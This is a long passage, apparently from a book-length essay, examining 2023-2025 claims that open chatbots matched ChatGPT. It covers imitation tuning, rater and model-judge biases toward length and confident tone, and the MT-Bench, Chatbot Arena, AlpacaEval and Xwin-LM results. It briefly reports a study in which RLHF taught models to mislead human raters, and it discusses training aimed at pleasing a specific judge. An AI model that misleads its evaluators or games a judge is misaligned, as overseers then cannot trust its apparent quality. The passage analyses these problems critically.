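To find out why people liked the answers, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitation models' writing resembled ChatGPT's. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so they also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The last column shows this comparison, a rough upper limit on how similar an imitation model's writing could be.

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
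|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation of length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model had ChatGPT's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens of training, and further training did not improve it. After 150 million tokens, the model used lists almost exactly when ChatGPT would. Over the same range, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell.

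In one example from the paper, the prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both use reward to train a program. REINFORCE makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, but its estimates are noisy. Actor-critic methods make learning steadier by adding a critic, a second component that predicts how much reward to expect. ChatGPT explained this in an opening paragraph, three numbered points and a summary. The imitation model's answer had a similar structure, with four points, but the first said that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE needs no critic, and the researchers judged the answer completely inaccurate. A worker who had never heard of either method would have had no reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

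### Why more answers did not help

LLaMA acquired its facts and skills from at least a trillion tokens of text, and the largest imitation set was less than a six-thousandth of that size. To explain their results, the researchers argued that so little tuning can hardly add knowledge and mainly teaches the model to express what it has already learned in the form a user wants. They credited this view to a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

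Training a smaller model on ChatGPT's answers may teach it to guess when those answers contain things it never learned. If nothing in LLaMA's weights connects "Change Clothes" with Jay-Z, training on the correct answer may fix that one fact. But it also rewards the model for confidently naming a singer when it has no idea who the singer was, so it will probably do the same the next time somebody asks about an obscure song. Readers who don't check the answer see only the confident tone, so they rate the model higher even though it is no more accurate.

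If this is right, people who want better open assistants should build better base models. It also implies a different view of competitive advantage from the one in Sernau's memo. Gudibande and colleagues expected companies with much stronger base models to keep their lead, while companies that tuned an ordinary model on private data would be easier to copy.

The evidence for the second half of the argument, that a better base model would close the gap, was weaker. Larger base models did score higher on every test, but the comparison included only three sizes, and the smallest model, GPT-2, differed from LLaMA in far more than size. None of the models reached ChatGPT's level, so the claim was still a prediction.

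The paper acknowledges that ChatGPT may have had some of the test questions in its training data, which would inflate its scores. This could make the gap look too wide, but it can't explain why imitation failed to raise the small models' scores. The paper also acknowledges that the researchers used only the simplest kind of imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce finished answers. They did not use ChatGPT's judgements as rewards for reinforcement learning, and they took whatever conversations were available instead of seeking out the most instructive ones. Both limitations of the method look more serious now that developers have distilled reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 into smaller open models (*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 2026).

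*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) was the closest re-test. The researchers tuned newer base models, mainly Llama 2, and checked, token by token, whether the untuned model would have chosen the same token. When they trained only small added matrices, as in QLoRA, it usually would have. The differences clustered in the first 5% of each sentence, so tuning had mainly taught the model how to begin. Going from 1,000 training examples to 326,000 made no significant difference.

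When Ghosh and colleagues let training change all the weights, the answers departed further from the base model's and became less accurate. Many of the false details came from similar items in the tuning data. A model trained on shortened versions of the same answers produced fewer false details, which fits the idea that training a model to copy long, detailed answers leads it to include details it hasn't learned. GPT-4 assigned many of the study's quality scores and human experts assigned others, so the scores are weaker evidence than the token counts, which didn't require a judge.

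More recent work makes the division between style and ability less clear. According to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), Lippmann and Yang found in 2025 that when small models are trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, much of their improvement comes from copying its style. This is perhaps because setting out a problem in steps helps a model solve it. Lists and a confident tone don't help a model answer a question about a singer.

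### Whether confident writing misleads raters

The Berkeley researchers believed that confident, well-organised answers had misled the crowd workers. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show it directly, because they did not report how many of the preferred answers contained mistakes. Two studies later in 2023 examined how raters judged answers known to be wrong.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 of the 80 Vicuna questions, choosing ones that needed no special expertise. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer, some correct and some with planted errors of fact, spelling or grammar, at lengths of about 100 and 50 words, then edited them by hand. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The judges were 377 crowd workers, GPT-4 and 20 "experts", defined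 as people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. The table gives Elo ratings for four of the versions.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

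The crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. Even when both answers were the same length, they would prefer the correct one to the one with major errors only 59% of the time. The experts would do so 83% of the time, but they judged just 200 comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise.

Some of this was probably inattention. The workers' ratings all lie close to 1000, as they would if many people had clicked almost at random, and their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08). But random clicking alone would not put a long wrong answer above a short right one. Whether the workers were careless or swayed by long answers hardly matters for judging a parity claim, since their votes are a poor measure of accuracy in both cases.

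GPT-4 was much better at spotting the factual errors, but it rated a correct answer in bad grammar below one with several major errors. Gudibande and colleagues had suspected that model judges might share human biases, and later judges sometimes have stronger ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that three newer model judges favoured flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In a small check on 30 pairs of answers, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five model judges liked visible formatting more than human readers did. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that model judges' verdicts on scientific ideas shifted with the writing style even when the content stayed the same.

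Wu and Aji varied the length of answers and the errors in them, but not how confident they sounded. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested confidence by giving several models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer, and the three researchers checked a sample themselves. The figures are the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

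| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors in them and the workers found fewer. The researchers found errors in assertive answers at eleven times the rate the workers did. The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so a lack of expertise is a weak explanation for what they missed. Hosking and colleagues checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, and they knew what they were looking for, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the drop in errors the workers reported as answers became more assertive doesn't depend on that check.

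In the same study, more assertive answers also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be because better answers tend to be more confident, but an analysis of individual errors suggests otherwise, since refusing to answer lowered the workers' overall score far more than a factual mistake did. Such raters are likely to favor a small model that always attempts an answer and sounds sure of it. Training a model on human approval can add to the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that such training made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

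The effect extends to ordinary readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. One of the models, a version of GPT-3.5, got 55% of its MMLU questions right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the doubt expressed in the explanations to the probabilities the models had computed for their answers, people judged much better which answers to believe. In the Berkeley imitation models, 98% of answers had the same authoritative tone, so readers had no such cue.

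## June 2023: harder questions, wider benchmarks and anonymous votes

In March, the Vicuna team announced that its model had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but said the figure needed more rigorous testing. By June, the team had done much of that testing, using a harder set of questions called MT-Bench and the public voting site Chatbot Arena. ChatGPT was clearly ahead on both. Also in June, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published a third comparison, based mostly on exam scores, and ChatGPT led that one too.

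### MT-Bench

GPT-4 had written the March questions. The team wrote the 80 MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extraction (finding facts in a supplied text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. The team chose these categories after looking at what visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena.

Every question has a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, it must find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then find an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a model that calculated the first answer correctly can give x = 2 as the second if it makes the connection.

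GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and a model's score is its average over the 160 answers. The scores below come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*. The last column gives each model's relative score, calculated as it was in the spring.

| Model | MT-Bench score | Share of ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 113.2% |
| ChatGPT | 7.94 | 100% |
| Vicuna-33B (new in June) | 7.12 | 89.7% |
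| Guanaco-33B | 6.53 | 82.2% |
| Guanaco-65B | 6.41 | 80.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 80.5% |
| Koala-13B | 5.35 | 67.4% |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 57.1% |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 2.61 | 32.9% |

Vicuna-13B went from 92% to about 81%, and Guanaco-65B from 99.3% to about 81%. The grading had changed as well as the questions, so these drops don't measure how much the spring figures were inflated. In March GPT-4 marked two answers side by side, while in June it marked one answer at a time, with a different prompt. Zheng and colleagues had also retrained Vicuna on 125,000 shared conversations instead of 70,000.

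The bottom row shows how much the scale had changed. Untuned LLaMA scored about 68% of ChatGPT's points under the March method and 33% under the new one. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT each model closed. Vicuna-13B closed about three quarters of it in March and (6.39 − 2.61) / (7.94 − 2.61), or 71%, in June. By this measure Vicuna did about as well as before, and most of the drop in its percentage of ChatGPT's score comes from the lower baseline set by LLaMA.

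That explanation doesn't apply to Guanaco-65B. In May it had covered nearly the whole distance and was four points ahead of Vicuna-13B. On MT-Bench it covered 71%, the same as Vicuna-13B, which is a fifth of its size, and slightly less than Guanaco-33B.

For a short time the leaderboard also showed win rates on the same questions. Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20230619* (2023) gives 26% for Guanaco-33B and 44% for Vicuna-33B, apparently against ChatGPT, whose cell is blank. Guanaco-33B had 82% of ChatGPT's score and won about a quarter of the comparisons. Models with similar scores didn't always have similar win rates. WizardLM-30B, another open model, scored 0.11 below Vicuna-33B but won just 23% of its comparisons.

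### Weak subjects and second questions

LMSYS found that Vicuna-13B was well behind in extraction, coding and mathematics. Zheng and colleagues also published each model's average win rate against the other models in their study, by category. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment and shows how often GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers.

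| Category | ChatGPT wins | Vicuna-13B wins | Gap | GPT-4 keeps its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 18.0% | 45.8 | 86% |
| Role play | 60.6% | 39.2% | 21.4 | 68% |
| Extraction | 48.8% | 29.2% | 19.6 | 78% |
| Coding | 55.0% | 36.9% | 18.1 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 32.6% | 20.1% | 12.5 | 76% |
| Writing | 50.9% | 39.7% | 11.2 | 42% |
| Humanities | 53.8% | 47.5% | 6.3 | 36% |
| Science | 52.8% | 47.0% | 5.8 | 44% |

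Vicuna came closest to ChatGPT in science, the humanities and writing, the three categories in which GPT-4 most often reversed its verdicts. The models may really have been similar there. But those questions mostly call for a short essay, and GPT-4 reversed more than half of its verdicts on similar essays, so its verdicts are weak evidence of which one is better. The gap in reasoning is small because ChatGPT did badly too.

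Several open models also fell further behind ChatGPT on the follow-up questions. Vicuna-13B's average score dropped from 6.81 on first answers to 5.96 on second answers, Guanaco-33B's from 6.88 to 6.18, and Koala's from 6.08 to 4.63. ChatGPT's dropped only from 8.08 to 7.81. Vicuna-13B thus scored 84% of ChatGPT's average on the first question and 76% on the second. However, the open model WizardLM-30B lost only a quarter of a point, less than ChatGPT did, while Anthropic's proprietary Claude lost half a point.

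The March evaluation of Vicuna and the Alpaca test both used single requests, so neither could have shown Vicuna's weaker performance on follow-up questions. That weakness accounts for about a third of Vicuna's drop from 92% to 81%. The rest had already appeared on the first question.

### 42,000 votes

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions, and its unpaid visitors can continue the conversation with both models before they vote. In the first table, LMSYS rated only open models, and Vicuna-13B ranked first. A week later it added ChatGPT, which rated 72 points above Vicuna. By 19 June the site had collected 42,000 votes. The win rates below are calculated from the rating gaps in the June table, using the formula given earlier.

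| Model | Arena rating | Expected win rate against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1227 | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 1130 | – |
| Guanaco-33B | 1065 | 41% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1061 | 40% |
| PaLM-Chat-Bison (Google) | 1038 | 37% |
| Koala-13B | 992 | 31% |
| Alpaca-13B | 930 | 24% |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 826 | 15% |

Guanaco-65B, the model with the 99.3% claim, had no Arena rating, so this comparison uses the 33-billion-parameter version (97.8% in May). Visitors preferred ChatGPT to Guanaco-33B about three times in five, a clear but not overwhelming lead. Vicuna-13B, which cost a few hundred dollars to tune, was winning two in five of its comparisons with ChatGPT. Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-33B also rated slightly above PaLM-Chat-Bison, a proprietary model from Google. The March announcement had compared Vicuna with both ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and its claim about Bard seems to have been more accurate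 than its claim about ChatGPT.

The Arena votes put Guanaco-33B 65 points behind ChatGPT. A month earlier, the votes of paid raters in the Guanaco study had put it 93 points ahead.

Some of that swing comes from the questions. Dettmers and colleagues remarked that the 80 Vicuna questions favoured open models, while the 953 Open Assistant messages favoured ChatGPT. With GPT-4 judging both sets, Guanaco-33B led ChatGPT by 26 points on the Vicuna questions and trailed it by 13 on the Open Assistant messages. That 39-point difference is about a quarter of the swing. Arena prompts could have moved the result further, since they include a good deal of programming.

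Differences between the raters probably explain much of the rest. Mechanical Turk workers read answers to other people's questions and are paid for finishing. Arena visitors write their own questions, often know what a good answer would look like, and can ask a follow-up or try running the code. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it fits the odd result that the paid raters placed the smallest Guanaco level with models many times its size.

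Arena votes also have weaknesses. The voters are volunteers interested in chatbots, most write in English, and nothing requires them to check facts. In the first week, LMSYS also chose many of the pairings based on which models it expected to be strong. Vicuna's makers ran the site, but the worry that this favored their model can be set aside because Vicuna ranked behind ChatGPT.

### The same models two years later

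Arena ratings drift as new models join, so only the gaps between models in the same table can be compared across tables. Below is ChatGPT's lead over each model, in points, in three tables. The second table comes from a copy in Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025). The third covers only harder prompts and comes from *Text Arena* (2025) by LMArena, as the site was later named.

| ChatGPT's lead over | June 2023 | June 2025 | October 2025, harder prompts |
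|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | not rated | 15 | 63 |
| Vicuna-13B | 69 | 64 | 97 |
| Guanaco-33B | 65 | 73 | 124 |
| Koala-13B | 138 | 141 | 195 |
| Alpaca-13B | 200 | 204 | 225 |

The first two columns agree closely, even though the June 2025 table rests on many more votes. They don't compare exactly the same models. ChatGPT in the 2025 tables is a version from January 2024, and a table from Hugging Face (2023) shows that by September 2023 the leaderboard's Vicuna-13B was a new version built on Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. The choice of ChatGPT version also matters, since OpenAI's November 2023 version did oddly badly in the Arena and stood only 26 points above Vicuna-13B in the June 2025 table. However, Guanaco, Koala and Alpaca stayed the same, and the gaps between their scores and ChatGPT's barely changed.

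Vicuna-33B is the exception. LMSYS rated it 19 points below ChatGPT in December 2023, equivalent to winning 47% of comparisons, and the gap was 15 points in June 2025. That is practically a tie, though the Vicuna team had never claimed parity for this model. Ordinary visitors liked the two about equally even though Vicuna-33B scored 59.2% on MMLU, a knowledge test, against ChatGPT's 70.0%. On harder prompts the gap widened to 63 points, or a win rate of 41%.

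A natural suspicion is that the open models owed some of their votes to long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 the Arena team began to adjust for this. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the ordinary ratings come from a regression that predicts each vote from which two models were playing. The adjusted version adds terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

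Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and the four z's measure how far the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The length term starts from (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two lengths in tokens, so a 20-token gap is big between answers of 40 and 20 tokens but negligible between answers of 520 and 500. The regression estimates how much of the voting each feature explains and attributes the rest to the models' strengths.

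Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one unit on the normalised scale would win about 56% of the time.

The adjustment helped ChatGPT more than it helped its imitators. In the June 2025 table, it raised ChatGPT from 144th place to 129th and Vicuna-13B from 177th to 169th, but left Guanaco-33B and Vicuna-33B where they were. This is only mild evidence that style had made the open models look better, because rank is a crude measure in a crowded table. LMSYS also acknowledges that if longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more reasoning, the regression will attribute real quality to style.

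LMArena does not say whether it applied the same adjustment to its October 2025 scores, so the adjustment may explain some of the wider gaps in them. The Guanaco figure is also based on only 516 votes and has a margin of error of 26 points either way.

### Could GPT-4 be trusted to mark the answers?

MT-Bench still depends on GPT-4's marks, so Zheng and colleagues tested the judge as well, alongside ChatGPT and Claude.

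The order of the answers influenced ChatGPT and Claude as judges even more than it influenced GPT-4. When the answers were swapped, ChatGPT kept its verdict in 46% of cases and Claude in 24%. Claude also favored the answer labeled "Assistant A", whichever position it was in. GPT-4 was consistent 74% of the time when comparing ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, and 99% when comparing ChatGPT with untuned LLaMA. Scoring one answer at a time, as MT-Bench does, avoids this problem.

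To test for a bias towards length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and had GPT-4 pad them. A list of five points became a list of ten, in which the first five only reworded the others. ChatGPT and Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2. Crude repetition rarely misled GPT-4, but it may still favour longer answers when the extra text looks like new content.

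The evidence for self-preference was thin. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while ChatGPT showed no such tendency. GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some other models, and the researchers decided they had too little data to call the self-preference a bias.

GPT-4 also misjudged answers to mathematics problems, often ones it could solve itself. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 19. But when it judged one answer of 19 and another of 20 with the working written out, it followed the faulty working step by step and declared 20 correct. When told to solve the problem first, it still made such mistakes in 6 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution that it had written in a separate session.

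The study's main finding, that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, is based on around 3,000 votes by 58 experts, mostly graduate students, whom the team paid about $35 an hour. GPT-4 agreed with the experts as often when it scored answers one at a time, with the scores converted into preferences, as when it compared answers directly. In a sample of Arena votes, excluding ties, its direct comparisons matched visitors' choices 87% of the time.

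The six models in the MT-Bench study ranged from GPT-4 to untuned LLaMA, so many pairs were easy to judge. Agreement would have been lower if the models had been closer in quality.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have included points they had missed. Some people may also have given up a correct vote because the argument was fluent, which would fit what other researchers found about confident prose.

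When used to assess the parity claims, a judge like this can reliably tell 6.4 from 7.9, especially when tens of thousands of human votes agree, but it can't tell 6.41 from 6.39. Later models have also struggled with difficult pairs. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of model judges, a judge running on GPT-4o scored 56.6%, not much better than guessing. Using a model as judge has become common all the same, and *FairJudge* (2026) is one of the more recent attempts to remove the biases.

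### Tülu and six kinds of test

It is hard to tell from votes or model judges why one assistant is better than another. To study this, in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues tuned base models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on twelve sets of instruction data and gave the tuned models the same tests. The data included old academic tasks, conversations that volunteers had written, and answers from OpenAI's models. They tuned their own model, Tülu, on a mixture of seven of the sets.

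Three of the tests were MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. BBH has 23 hard reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, each about a passage that contains the answer. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one by text-davinci-003, and the score is the percentage of times it chooses the model's.

| Test | Tülu 65B | Best open model on that test | ChatGPT | Best open model as share of ChatGPT |
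|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.2 | 61.3 | 67.9 | 90% |
| GSM8K | 59.0 | 60.0 | 76.0 | 79% |
| BBH | 54.4 | 58.1 | 66.1 | 88% |
| TyDiQA | 56.6 | 58.8 | 51.9 | 113% |
| HumanEval (ten tries) | 49.4 | 56.2 | 88.4 | 64% |
| AlpacaEval | 61.8 | 73.6 | 83.6 | 88% |
| Average | 56.7 | – | 72.3 | 87% |

The paper's best-known figure, that open models averaged 87% of ChatGPT's performance, favors the open models in two ways. It averages the best open model's result on each test, so no single model achieved it, and on BBH the best was LLaMA before any tuning. It also includes TyDiQA, on which open models beat ChatGPT, although the paper's text describes Tülu as behind ChatGPT on every test. Without TyDiQA, the average is about 82%.

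On TyDiQA, as on Natural Questions, a chatty reply loses points against a short reference answer, which may explain ChatGPT's low score. When the researchers tuned the largest LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations, its TyDiQA score dropped from 56.8 to 31.6.

The paper reports that the best open models reached 73% of GPT-4's performance on average, though the scores in the revised version work out nearer 71%. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the test questions were in the training data for OpenAI's models.

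The researchers therefore checked whether people saw the same gap. Eighteen raters, all researchers or students with at least a bachelor's degree, compared answers to 332 prompts and could look things up. They also judged Tülu 65B to be well short of ChatGPT. The prompts included all 80 of the Vicuna questions, on which Mechanical Turk workers had preferred several open models to ChatGPT. Tülu wasn't among those models, so this isn't a direct re-test, but it is another reason to doubt the workers' ratings. Even in this group, pairs of raters agreed on only 72% of the comparisons they shared, counting half an agreement when one of the two called a tie.

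The raters also marked whether each answer was acceptable on its own, and their judgments sometimes contradicted GPT-4's preferences. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave the 7-billion-parameter Tülu a win rate of 48.6%, against 43.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model tuned only on human-written data. But the raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often, and it scored 60.4% on MMLU against Tülu's 44.8%. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the answers.

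### Whether broader imitation could still help

The Berkeley researchers had concluded that more ChatGPT answers would not close the gap. Wang and colleagues agreed that existing data had not closed it, but they thought imitation could still bring large improvements if the examples covered enough different skills, because each dataset raised different scores. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on worked solutions raised its GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.0%. Training it on programming examples written by an OpenAI model raised its HumanEval score from 16.2% to 21.3% with one try per problem.

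Training on ShareGPT conversations, the main data used in the Berkeley experiment, raised the GSM8K score to 27.0%, nearly double the base model's. It made no difference on HumanEval with one try (16.1%). On MMLU it added seven points when the model saw no worked examples but only 1.3 points when it saw five, so much of the improvement may have come from understanding what the test required. Both groups were partly right, because chat logs taught little that a multiple-choice exam would measure, while examples aimed at a particular skill did improve it.

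The researchers compared a mixture of human-written data with the full Tülu mixture, which adds answers from OpenAI's models. On the five tests that don't use a model judge, the addition raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average from 40.1 to 42.9. The 65-billion-parameter model's average rose only from 55.6 to 55.7, because a gain in coding was offset by small losses elsewhere. ChatGPT averaged 70.1 on those tests. In this experiment, at least, the imitation data then available barely improved the best open base model.

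A better base model helped much more. After Meta released Llama 2, the researchers tuned its 13-billion-parameter version on the same Tülu mixture, and the average on the five tests rose from 42.9 to 50.7.

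## June 2023 to 2024: AlpacaEval, the claim to have passed GPT-4, and the correction for length

By June 2023, MT-Bench and the Arena votes had ranked the open models released that spring clearly below ChatGPT. In September, a team called Xwin-LM announced that its open model had passed GPT-4. The evidence came from AlpacaEval, an automatic test on which a model could score much higher just by writing longer answers.

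### One opponent and 805 requests

The Stanford group behind Alpaca built AlpacaEval as a quick check to run while developing a model. It has 805 requests from five older collections. As Wang and colleagues list them, 252 come from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala's test set and 129 from Anthropic, and the other 80 are the Vicuna questions. The model under test answers each request once. GPT-4 then chooses between that answer and a stored one by text-davinci-003. The software shuffles the order of the two answers, and

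win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × draws) / 805.

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline, so nobody has to compare each model with all the others. At the prices in the AlpacaEval documentation, judging all 805 pairs cost about $11 in GPT-4 fees, while crowd workers would have charged about $240. The documentation lists GPT-4 at 95.3%, ChatGPT at 86.1%, Guanaco-65B at 71.8%, Vicuna-13B at 70.4% and Alpaca-7B at 26.5%. At this stage, AlpacaEval, like the other June tests, put ChatGPT well ahead of the models that were said to match it.

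The developers checked the judge against crowd workers. Four workers compared the answers to each of about 650 requests. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, and a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time.

The developers knew about the length bias from the start. When two answers differed noticeably in length, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time and the workers 64%. Since GPT-4 and the workers seemed to share the bias, the developers did not correct for it, though they suspected it came more from how they collected votes than from what people really want. They also warned that the requests might make open models look closer to the best proprietary ones than they were. Nearly a third of the requests came from Self-Instruct, the set LMSYS had rejected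 in March because it was too easy for good chatbots.

### Two questions out of 805

The Xwin-LM team reported that its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters and was based on Llama 2, had a win rate of 95.57% on AlpacaEval, compared with 95.28% for GPT-4. The team called it the first model to surpass GPT-4 on that benchmark. A copy of the leaderboard in *Reflection-Tuning* (2023) lists 761 wins and 12 draws for GPT-4, which leaves 32 losses. If each draw counts as half a win, GPT-4 scored 767 points out of 805, and Xwin's percentage is equivalent to about 769 points.

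The lead was therefore about two questions. The standard error of GPT-4's score was 0.72 percentage points, or about six questions, so the lead was too small to show that either model was better.

The team also published a second figure, which showed a lead too large to be due to chance. When GPT-4 judged Xwin-70B's answers directly against its own, Xwin won 60.61% of the time. In October, Xwin-LM (2023) reported that the new 7-billion-parameter version had also beaten GPT-4, in 59.83% of comparisons, and that the 13-billion-parameter version had done so in 70.36%. The table puts these win rates beside MMLU scores that the team published on the same page.

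| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against GPT-4 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-70B (September) | 95.57 | 60.61 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4 | 95.28 | 50.00 | – |
| Xwin-13B (October) | 93.22 | 70.36 | 56.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 92.66 | 51.19 | 63.9 |
| Xwin-13B (September) | 91.76 | 55.30 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT | 89.37 | 16.60 | – |
| Xwin-7B (October) | 89.31 | 59.83 | 50.0 |
| Xwin-7B (September) | 87.35 | 47.57 | 49.7 |

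The two columns of win rates are inconsistent. Xwin-7B lost to text-davinci-003 more than twice as often as GPT-4 did, on about 86 questions compared with GPT-4's 38. On the Elo scale, that would put Xwin-7B roughly 150 points behind GPT-4. It should then win about 29% of their direct comparisons, but the reported figure is twice that.

ChatGPT's row is even harder to believe. Visitors' votes in the Arena's June table implied that ChatGPT would beat GPT-4 about 36% of the time. In this table its win rate against GPT-4 is 16.6%, a third of the September version of Xwin-7B's. If 59.83% proves that a 7-billion-parameter model had passed GPT-4, then the same table also proves that the September version, which scored 49.7% on MMLU, was far better than ChatGPT.

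The most likely explanation is length. *Reflection-Tuning* reproduces the leaderboard, which gives average answer lengths of 307 characters for text-davinci-003, 827 for ChatGPT, 1,365 for GPT-4 and 1,894 for the September Xwin-7B. Almost any modern assistant looks thorough beside text-davinci-003, so those comparisons probably depended mostly on whether the newer model had made a mistake. When two answers to an easy request were both acceptable, the longer one had the advantage, and that was usually Xwin's.

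One of the team's examples shows how this works. Asked for the French for "good evening", GPT-4 gave the word in one short sentence. Xwin-70B gave the same word, then explained when people use it, what its two halves mean and how to pronounce it, in about five times as many words. A person learning French might well prefer the longer answer, so the extra length isn't necessarily all padding, but that preference wouldn't show which model knows more French.

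In the other example, somebody puts a plate on top of an apple and carries the plate to the dining room. GPT-4 wrongly placed the apple in the dining room. Xwin correctly placed it in the kitchen, then added that it was under the plate.

Xwin's October models won more often than the September ones but scored about the same on exams. Xwin-13B's win rate against GPT-4 rose by 15 points, while its MMLU score stayed at 56.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 12 points against GPT-4 and 0.3 on MMLU. It beat text-davinci-003 nine times out of ten, but its MMLU score was still below the 56.9% that the team listed for that model.

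### Learning what the judge likes

*Xwin-LM* (Ni, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of a later set of these models. The team first tuned Llama 2 on 6,206 shared conversations with GPT-4. Next they had the tuned model write two answers to each of about 240,000 prompts, asked GPT-4 which was better, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict GPT-4's choices. The tuned 70-billion-parameter model then wrote 64 answers to each of some 96,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them.

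The team trained the assistant on the top-scoring answers and finally applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer of a pair more probable relative to the worse one. GPT-4 judged the finished assistant on AlpacaEval.

The assistant had been trained with a reward model that in effect imitated GPT-4, the judge on AlpacaEval. Answers that the reward model scored higher also won more often on AlpacaEval, so the imitation was a good one. Ni and colleagues considered it an advantage to use GPT-4 for both training and testing, since improvements in training then carried over to the test. That helps in building a model that GPT-4 rates highly, but it makes the result much weaker as evidence of having passed GPT-4, because the training could teach GPT-4's quirks as readily as its good judgement.

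They also tested what the training had changed. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote one answer per question, training after the first step raised its AlpacaEval score by 7.41 points. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the gain was only 1.05 points. The model could already write answers that scored well with GPT-4 as the judge, and training made it write them more reliably. This helps users, who normally get one answer, but it gives little reason to think that the model had become more capable.

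Xwin-LM stayed at the top of AlpacaEval until November 2023. The final 70-billion-parameter model in the 2024 paper scored 96.9% on it, ahead of 93.8% for GPT-4's June 2023 version and 93.4% for ChatGPT. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was also the judge but the questions were harder, the model scored 7.90, against 8.39 for ChatGPT and 9.18 for GPT-4. Ni and colleagues acknowledged that the model sometimes made things up, and that they had not worked on follow-up questions, which make up half of MT-Bench.

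### How much length was worth

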